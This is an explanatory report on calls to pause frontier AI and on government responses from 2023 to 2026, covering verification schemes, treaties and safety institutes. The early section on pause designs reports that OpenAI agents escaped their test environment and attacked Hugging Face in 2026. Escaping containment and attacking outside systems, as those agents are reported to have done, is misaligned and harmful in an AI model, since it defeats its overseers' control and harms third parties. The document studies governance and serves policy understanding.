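# From calls to pause frontier AI to safety institutes, summits and voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2026

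## What a pause, a safety institute and a voluntary commitment are

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, brought the idea of stopping AI development to a wide public in March 2023. Its signatories called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Within eight months governments had responded by obtaining pledges from companies, holding an international summit and setting up institutes to test AI models, but none had ordered a pause. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies asked for a slower pace, and governments responded with further accords, calls and another summit.

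Much of the debate depends on a few terms that people use loosely. *Frontier AI* is the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with those in training to surpass them. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported that the governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 used the term similarly, for highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task. A *pause* is a temporary stop, whether voluntary or imposed, to training or deploying AI systems above a stated level. A pause imposed by governments is a *moratorium*. A *slowdown* is a deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier development without a full stop, which its advocates in 2026 also call "pacing".

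### How a frontier model is made, and where it could be stopped

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, describes how developers build these models in stages. First, workers collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In the next stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the data through a neural network, a mesh of connected processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes mistakes. Those strengths are the model's *weights*, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. A *training run* is one such round of adjustment from start to finish. For frontier models, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Compute* means both the chips and the infrastructure around them, and the number of calculations they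 perform. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The next stage is post-training, in which the developer refines the model on narrower material and by reinforcement learning, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The developer alternates rounds of post-training with *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The company then combines the model with other software and releases it, either as a service on its own computers or as "open weights" that anyone may download. Its staff may use the model long before customers do.

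A pause could fall at any of these points. Before pre-training, someone can withhold chips or cap compute, since a run of this size is hard to do without a great many chips. The developer can also stop a run partway, or stop the reinforcement learning that comes later. After testing, it can decide not to release the model, but thieves can still steal the weights and the company can still use the model to help build the next one. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes where this leads. In recursive self-improvement, a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic does not claim to have reached that point yet. A pause that covers only release does little to address concerns about this process.

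A company can withdraw a model after release if it runs the model on its own machines, but nobody can recall open weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went out of service for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls.

The open letter was aimed at large training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements now come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger training runs. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) concludes that a treaty capping training compute would not pause AI development, even if the cap were lower than what companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. A stop to large pre-training runs would therefore hold back a smaller part of progress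 in 2026 than in 2023.

### Four designs for a pause

When one company pauses alone, only its own management has to agree. OpenAI did this in 2026, after some 1,200 of its AI agents (systems that act on their own through software tools) escaped their test environment in July and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. Outsiders can check such a pause only as far as the company gives them access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that every frontier company host outside evaluators with access like an employee's, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

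The usual objection to one company pausing alone is that its rivals will carry on. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a solitary pause "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. This objection is fair if the aim is to slow the whole field, but weaker if a company pauses to repair its own safeguards, because the repair is useful whatever the others do.

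**Companies stop together.** This requires every developer at or near the frontier to agree, and each needs proof that the others have stopped. Felstead calls a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett the most developed proposal of its kind. Under the scheme, testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the capability, reduce the danger, and resume work when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses. Fortune reported that the AI company employees who published a letter in July 2026 wanted a similar arrangement, with a verifiable slowdown that holds every company to the same rules at the same time.

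American competition law is an obstacle to a joint pause by AI companies. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, and agreements to limit output are the classic example. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even useful safety work between companies. A joint pause is the hardest case because the firm commitments, notification, checks and penalties for defectors that would make it hold would also be evidence of an agreement. Safety is not a sure defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows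 that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risk, but a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

**One state imposes a moratorium.** A legislature, or a government that already has the power, can do this without the companies' agreement. The state's own regulator can check compliance, using whatever inspection rights the law grants. This removes the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. However, the moratorium does not bind foreign competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that US companies and policymakers fear stopping alone would give China the lead.

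How quickly would a rival catch up? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the follower's progress as a sum of two parts:

*follower's progress per month = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)*

The second part is diffusion, the knowledge that leaks from the leader to the follower, and δ is the fraction of the gap it closes each month, about a tenth in Gan's calibration. As the gap shrinks, there is less left to copy, so a leader that halts stays ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, and 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. Gan takes both the six months and the twelve from a published scenario, so the twelve is not a measurement of how long China or any other follower would need. Finke puts the actual American lead at about seven months. On this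 reasoning, a country in the lead could pause alone for a limited time without being overtaken.

**States agree on a verified international halt.** At least the United States and China would have to sign. Finke assumes that China and all NATO members sign, while some weaker states stay out. *Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a technical body with staff from several signatory states, which could do the checking.

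Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out how inspectors might establish that nobody is holding a forbidden training run:

1. They find the chips. States declare what they have, and inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and put up cameras so that none leave unseen.
2. They set aside the sites that are too small for a large run. This is risky, because developers can increasingly spread one run over many sites, and a cluster of 5,000 chips may be one piece of something bigger.
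3. They check the rest. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors re-run a sample of that work on computers both sides trust, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation.

Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little for joint training. Visits and counting could start at once, but most of the other methods needed years of research when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024. All of this depends on access to the building, because a data centre training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes, as a columnist observes in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

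If training were halted, researchers could still improve the algorithms. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore also restricts research that contributes to frontier development. Such research is much harder to inspect than a large cluster of chips.

The agreement also becomes harder to maintain over time. In Gan's model, the world's compute doubles every six months while the models stand still, so the later a state starts cheating, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. The follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months to 5.74 by the end of the second year. A shorter warning requires closer monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes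 the agreement not worth signing. The individual figures deserve little trust because they rest on assumed national payoffs, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers. It suggests that a long halt would also have to restrict the building of data centres.

Someone must also decide when a pause ends. Finke examined the major treaties on nuclear, biological and environmental dangers and found that none included criteria for declaring its purpose achieved. Finke recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for proceeding safely.

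### What governments adopted instead

Of the instruments that governments took up after March 2023, only binding law can force a company to end a training run.

A *summit declaration* is a joint text in which governments state shared aims. At Bletchley, 28 governments and the EU agreed to identify AI risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop national policies. At New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) describes its main tools as voluntary and non-binding. A declaration cannot slow a training run, but it can prepare the way for something that would. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General,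 had such a use in mind at the Bridgetown summit in Barbados in November 2026, where he called on states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. His technology envoy had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

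A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a company or state has no legal obligation to keep. Several companies have promised to halt training under stated conditions. They can do this because they control the chips, but they can also change their minds.

An *AI safety institute* is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to block a release. Britain announced the first a week before the Bletchley summit, where the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced another inside NIST, the federal standards agency. An institute cannot end a training run, though its findings may persuade someone who can. It examines models that companies hand over, whereas an international halt would require making sure that nobody is secretly training another.

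*Binding law* could forbid training runs above a certain size, or require developers to stop when a model passes a capability threshold. In June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to require such a stop. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers and treats the size of a training run as one sign of risk, but it does not forbid large runs. The European Commission's powers to enforce the act date from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Company leaders say they want some kind of law. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Amodei has called regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing"; The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him and attacks the idea as a scheme to protect incumbents.

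### Where the debate stood before March 2023

OpenAI itself raised the idea of limiting AI training. On 24 February 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, on how the company meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans (date from Bashir, 2023, *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*). OpenAI wrote that it might one day be important for the leading developers to agree to limit "the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". It also favoured public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and wanted major governments to have insight into the largest runs. It rejected stopping AGI development for ever as neither possible nor desirable, and gave no date or threshold for the other measures.

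Readers disagreed about the value of OpenAI's statement. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI to an oil company that issues a fine statement on climate change and promises to act once the threat is real. Bashir doubted the premise, arguing that the models of the day had fundamental limitations and that it was too early to plan for general intelligence. The open letter accepted the company's remark about compute, quoting it and adding, "We agree. That point is now."

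| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a six-month pause |
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary pledges at the White House |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit: 28 governments and the EU sign a declaration |
| November 2023 | The United States announces a safety institute, days after Britain |
| May 2024 | Second summit, in Seoul |
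| February 2025 | Third summit, in Paris |
| November 2025 | Researchers publish a draft treaty for an international halt |
| February 2026 | Fourth summit, in New Delhi: 86 countries and two organisations endorse a declaration |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic writes that the world should have the option to slow or pause |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies publish a letter for a verified slowdown |
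| 2 August 2026 | Start date of the European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some of its own training |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agree |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown summit: Guterres calls for talks on a common risk framework |

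## The open letter of March 2023 and its policy programme

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and works on dangers from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its staff wrote the open letter in consultation with the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It became public around 28 March, the date given by DAIR (2023), a research institute critical of the letter. People had shared it on social media before the embargo ended, and some had maliciously added the names of people who had not signed. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures.

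### What the letter asked for

The institute argued that developers should build powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that the larger the possible effects, the more confident they should be. It said companies were instead racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It therefore called on them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

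The letter called on companies to make the pause "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If they could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. It left most of the details open, including who would check on the companies, which governments would act, and how long they should wait. The Future of Life Institute also wrote that decisions about such technology "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which fits awkwardly with its asking those leaders to decide first.

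During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit the protocols. Any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A note to the letter cites the OECD's AI principles as precedent, but those set a much weaker standard, that a system pose no unreasonable safety risk. Work on existing models could continue, and the institute wanted more of that work to focus on making them accurate, interpretable and robust.

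The institute was not consistent about how long the pause would last. It was "at least 6 months" in the letter and simply six months in the FAQ nine days later. In April the institute described its request as a pause until companies had protocols that ensured safety beyond a reasonable doubt. A pause on those terms could have lasted for years, since by the institute's own account nobody could yet reliably control these systems.

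The policy programme came from a separate paragraph about governments, which did not require anyone to pause AI development. Its proposals were new regulatory authorities, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of compute, ways to tell real content from synthetic, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to handle the economic and political disruption that AI will cause.

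The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed. So did three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Sam Altman of OpenAI did not.

### The seven recommendations

Three weeks later, on 12 April, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief containing seven recommendations for governments, which it offered "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". A government could adopt all seven while training continued, and a reader who thought the pause hopeless could still support them. The institute still wanted a pause as well. It admitted that six months might be too short to carry out the programme, but argued that a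 pause would "hold the moving target still" while lawmakers worked.

1. **Audits and certificates.** Accredited outside auditors would test a model for dangers such as use in weapons, and its developer could not release it without a certificate. This would apply to general-purpose models, to models trained with a lot of compute, and to systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. The United States had only a voluntary framework, under which a company could simply accept the risks it created for everyone else.
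2. **Control of compute.** Anyone who wanted a large amount of specialised computing power would first have to complete a risk assessment. Governments would monitor data centres, sellers of chips and cloud time would check who their customers were, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Of the seven, this comes closest to a pause.
3. **National AI agencies.** The institute took over a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek. An agency would decide which systems were advanced enough to need oversight, demand assessments of their impact, and have the power to act on what it found.
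4. **Liability.** Developers of general-purpose models would be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. A company that deployed the model with the developer's authorisation could share the liability.
5. **Leaks.** In early March 2023 someone leaked Meta's model LLaMA, and a month later Meta still did not know who. The institute wanted governments to require a hidden mark inside each model so that its developer could trace and sue the leaker.
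6. **Safety research.** The brief cites an estimate that about 100 people worldwide worked full time on making AI safe, against nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022. If governments built national AI laboratories, at least a quarter of the resources should go to safety.
7. **AI-generated content.** People should be able to find out whether content is synthetic and whether they are talking to a machine. The institute also wanted a duty of loyalty, so that a chatbot that books flights could not quietly favour an airline for its developer's profit.

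Some of the letter's proposals soon became policy. In *The Pause Letter* (2024), a review of the first year, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director and the letter's organiser, welcomed two measures in particular. President Biden had signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

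| Recommendation | What governments did | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and certificates | US order on sharing test results; EU assessments for high-risk uses; Chinese security assessments before launch | Independent certification of every powerful general-purpose model |
| Control of compute | The AI Act treats the size of a training run as one sign of risk | A risk assessment before anyone gets the chips |
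| National AI agencies | Enforcement powers for the European Commission; safety institutes in Britain and the United States | Power for the institutes to block a release |
| Liability | Little or nothing by March 2024, in Aguirre's judgement | Strict liability for developers |
| Leaks | No measure that Aguirre mentions | Cybersecurity standards, which he was still requesting |
| Safety research | Public money for the safety institutes | Broader public funding, which he was still requesting |
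| AI-generated content | Disclosure rules for chatbots in the AI Act and, since 2019, in California | A duty of loyalty |

Governments were more willing to make developers disclose information than to make them seek permission. A developer might have to report its tests or tell users that they were talking to a machine, but in the West it could usually train and release a general-purpose model without approval. China went further in April 2023, when its internet regulator published draft rules that would require companies to submit security assessments before launching generative AI services, according to Business Recorder's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control ‘very powerful’ AI systems*. The brief came out in the same month, so it can hardly have caused them.

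The institute deserves limited credit for the European law too, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act almost two years before the letter. But the letter did affect the argument over what the act should cover. The original proposal regulated particular high-risk uses of AI and was a poor fit for models with many possible uses. In April 2023, less than a month after the letter, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) replied to it, including the two leading the negotiations on the act. They disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse the pause, but they promised rules tailored to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. They also asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a global summit on AI. One of the two negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache, called the demand for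 a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News.

The institute's FAQ mentions only one attempt to turn the letter into an official order, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter. That same week, the center asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to stop new releases of OpenAI's GPT models, but no order to pause followed.

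### Objections and replies

It was uncertain whether anyone could have enforced the pause. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). The institute replied that training compute is a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold, and that very few companies could train such models.

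That reasonably answers the question of definition, but it does not make the pause verifiable. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it had used for GPT-4, and the institute's own brief relied on an outsider's estimate. Governments did not yet monitor data centres in the way the institute recommended. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI might therefore have observed the pause for a while without changing its plans, and outsiders would have struggled to tell whether it was complying.

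Others feared that a pause would help rivals. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, opposed it "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The South China Morning Post reported that he preferred to bring everyone together as soon as possible to discuss guardrails, which is much closer to what governments later did. The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. Gan's model of catching up makes the first point plausible for a six-month pause, but not for one that lasts until someone has proved the systems safe.

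Competition among domestic companies is a harder case. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that the pause was aimed mainly at OpenAI. It covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so every company below that level could keep improving its models until it caught up, and several of those companies employed people who had signed. The institute could reply that it wanted to stop progress at the frontier whichever company was ahead, but this gave OpenAI little reason to agree. In the FAQ, the institute also argues that the companies themselves would like a pause and keep going only because of competition, so a public promise by all of them would relieve the pressure. No leading company made such a promise in 2023. The statements by Amodei and Altman in September 2026 suggest that the institute was at least partly right about what they wanted.

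Besides Schmidt, *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (Parisi, 2023) lists Bill Gates, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng among the opponents of a halt. Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. The institute conceded that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", the proposed length of the pause, but hoped that the proposal would build political will for them. This is a much weaker case for the pause itself, but it implies that the proposal could be useful even if no pause happened, and the European reply is some evidence of that.

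Some critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do. In the DAIR statement, researchers objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds", which they thought lead people to trust the systems too much and to blame the machine for what its builders do. They accused the institute of ignoring exploited workers, stolen data, floods of synthetic media and the concentration of power. The same researchers had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, which the letter cites first. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* is milder. It accepts that misinformation, lost jobs and safety are real risks, "but not in the way the letter implies".

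The institute replied that present and future harms both deserve work, and that AI's power was growing whatever one called it. DAIR was wrong to claim that the letter addresses none of the current harms, because the letter mentions propaganda and asks for watermarking and liability. But DAIR was right that the letter does not mention exploited workers or stolen data. The charge that loss of control was pure fantasy has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, though the attack does not show that GPT-4 was dangerous in 2023.

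The two camps disagreed more about the reasons for regulation than about regulation itself. DAIR wanted the law to require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them responsible for what their products do. Most of that would fit into the Future of Life Institute's policy brief, but DAIR did not call for a pause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger. He argued that it took more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also argued that researchers could not learn by trial and error, because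 the first failure would kill them. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computer clusters, track every specialised chip, and cap the compute allowed for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules, even at some risk of nuclear war.

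Readers argued about Yudkowsky's plan on the Effective Altruism Forum after a user posted extracts from *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One wrote that the plan makes sense if disaster is 99% likely and is "absolutely insane" if the figure is below 20%. Others replied that Yudkowsky was only being frank about what it means to treat AI like nuclear weapons, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come before any airstrike. Much of the disagreement depends on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows how to measure. Yudkowsky was more explicit than the institute about what a lasting halt would involve. The cap on compute, the tracking of chips and the need for every major state to join all reappear in later treaty proposals.

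### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had just left Google, among them. Meyer reported that Musk and Wozniak had not signed, and neither had anyone at Meta.

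The sentence contains no request to stop or take any other specific action. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that it does not specify how to reduce the risk or who should do so. The omission was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained that a longer text can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details". He hoped that others would now think about policies.

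Yudkowsky also signed the one-sentence statement. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, he said that it sounds true whether you think the problem is more or less under control or expect AI to kill everyone by default. "That's a tent large enough to include me", he wrote. Two months earlier he had refused to sign the open letter because it asked for too little, while Altman had criticised it for not specifying where a pause was needed. For both men to be able to sign the statement, it could not favour either a worldwide shutdown or another training run.

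Meyer suspected that company leaders liked the statement's vagueness because it let them make their technology sound powerful without supporting any action that might limit them. Altman's conduct gives this suspicion some support. He had called for regulation, including an agency to license the most powerful systems, but he threatened to leave Europe when the EU proposed a law, then partly withdrew the threat. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected to prioritising extinction, arguing that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Still, once the heads of the leading companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, officials could take up the issue without looking eccentric. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and said his government was looking at it carefully.

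The Future of Life Institute tried at once to attach demands to the statement, which it had not written. Its *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* proposes international agreements modelled on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and biological weapons, and an intergovernmental organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Domestically, governments should audit a developer's safety measures before any large training run. Developers would then need approval to deploy a powerful model, as drug companies do for a new medicine, and would have to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The institute also wanted to ban open publication of the most powerful models unless they met strict safety conditions.

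The last item on this list is a pause, but in a different form from the letter's. The institute now wanted to stop work on systems that "significantly exceed the current state-of-the-art", without naming GPT-4 or a number of months. This wording is looser, because the threshold would rise as the state of the art advanced unless someone fixed a date. The licensing scheme is stricter than anything in the letter, because a company would have to pass an audit before each large run and could be refused every time, with no six-month limit. The institute noted that two months after its letter there was "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

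### The accounts six months and a year later

When the six months ended in September 2023, no major developer had paused. Hurst, in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, noted that more companies had joined the race, with Meta releasing Llama 2 and Anthropic showing Claude 2. Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, said the institute had not expected such a response to its letter. The letter had been cited at a US Senate hearing, and the European Parliament had replied formally. Brakel was fairly happy with the AI Act, because the institute had argued since the first proposal that the law must cover general-purpose models like OpenAI's.

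The signatories who commented in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) disagreed on how much had changed. Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, found governments' efforts encouraging. The psychologist Gary Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the institute, said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded. The letter had achieved that aim, but he could have pursued it without asking for a pause.

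In September, Aguirre said he wanted leaders to be able to "steer and halt development when it becomes dangerous", but that the steering wheel and brakes did not yet exist. This amounts to conceding that governments could not have quickly imposed the moratorium that the letter had proposed as a fallback in March. The institute was now asking for measures that would give governments this ability, including registration of large collections of chips, audits, and licences that depended on proof of safety.

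In an interview for Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, Aguirre said he was "pretty hopeful" about the summit Britain was to hold at Bletchley Park in November, and considered the British process the best chance of "slowing down" AI development. Axios called this a subtle reframing of the original goal. He thought China had to play a leading part, and cited its chatbot approval process as proof that governments can slow releases if they want to. He said the voluntary pledges the White House had obtained from companies in July were "not nearly up to the task". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had hurt their own cause by acting as if only they cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

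British officials were promising less than Aguirre hoped for. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, spoke of a step forward and of creating "an institutional framework" for AI safety. In March 2024 Aguirre applauded, among other developments, the declaration that 28 countries had signed at Bletchley, but wrote in the same article that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside".

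## The British response of 2023: a taskforce, an institute and the Bletchley summit

The British government first planned to regulate AI lightly. It published the plan in March 2023 as a white paper, a statement of proposed policy, just as the open letter was drawing attention. On 29 March Politico ran the headline "UK goes light-touch on AI as Elon Musk sounds the alarm". The Institute for Government, a London think tank, feared that light regulation at home could reduce Britain's influence abroad if the United States and the EU agreed on stricter rules.

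Under the plan, existing regulators would each deal with AI in their own sector. Ben Brooks of Stability AI defended this approach before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September, arguing that safety means different things for a health service chatbot and a social media widget (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Regulating by sector is sensible for uses of AI, but it suits general-purpose models as poorly as the first draft of the EU's AI Act did.

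In April the government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, which would research the safety of these models and help Britain profit from them. On 18 June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). He would report directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the technology secretary. By then the government had also said that it would host a global summit on AI safety later in the year. The twelve members of the European Parliament who replied to the open letter had asked Brussels and Washington to convene such a summit.

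Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had obtained Britain's Covid vaccines, and gave it the same freedom to act quickly. James Phillips, quoted in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023), thought the new taskforce had a much trickier job because everyone had agreed on the need for a vaccine, whereas governments had no consensus about "whether AI is a big risk", let alone whether to regulate its development. Much of what Britain did over the next few months was an attempt to create that consensus.

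### Hogarth's essay and the job he took

Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, held a small stake in Anthropic and co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI. He had also signed the open letter, and in mid-April Hogarth (2023) called the letter "a valuable first step in slowing down the race" in a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it. He did not think it existed yet, but feared it could make humans obsolete or destroy them.

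Hogarth argued for slowing down partly because many researchers he knew at the leading companies privately admitted that they had no way to slow down and coordinate. He believed they would welcome government intervention. Few researchers at these companies worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His survey for 2021 found fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main companies, about 2% of the staff at DeepMind and 7% at OpenAI. The companies were also waiting for new chips, and Hogarth expected models trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times the compute of the largest existing ones. He therefore thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control "by regulating access to frontier hardware".

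He proposed two sets of rules for the longer term. Governments would treat narrowly useful AI like new medicines, which must pass trials. They would treat attempts at God-like AI like gain-of-function research, which alters viruses to study what they might become and which authorities have sometimes halted. In a thought experiment he called the Island, experts would do this work in one sealed, highly secure facility. Anyone else's attempts would be illegal, and nothing could leave the Island for sale until it was provably safe. His precedent was Cern, the intergovernmental laboratory that runs the largest particle accelerator. The proposal goes well beyond the six-month pause in the open letter, because private companies would have to give up the work permanently.

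The job he accepted in June included none of these restrictions. The taskforce was to study risks and inform work on "international guardrails", such as shared safety standards, but it received no authority over chips or training runs. In the announcement of his appointment, Hogarth repeated one complaint from the essay, that safety research had too few resources while AI's capabilities accelerated. In April he had concluded that the world should both slow the race and spend more on safety, but the announcement addressed only the spending.

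He did gain something he had wanted: the UK government said that AI companies had now promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models for safety research. In his essay, he had objected that only private companies could examine the most powerful models before they were trained to behave, with no oversight by governments or academics. He had also urged governments to question company leaders under oath and demand full records of the security problems they had found. Voluntary access could provide some of the same information without compulsion.

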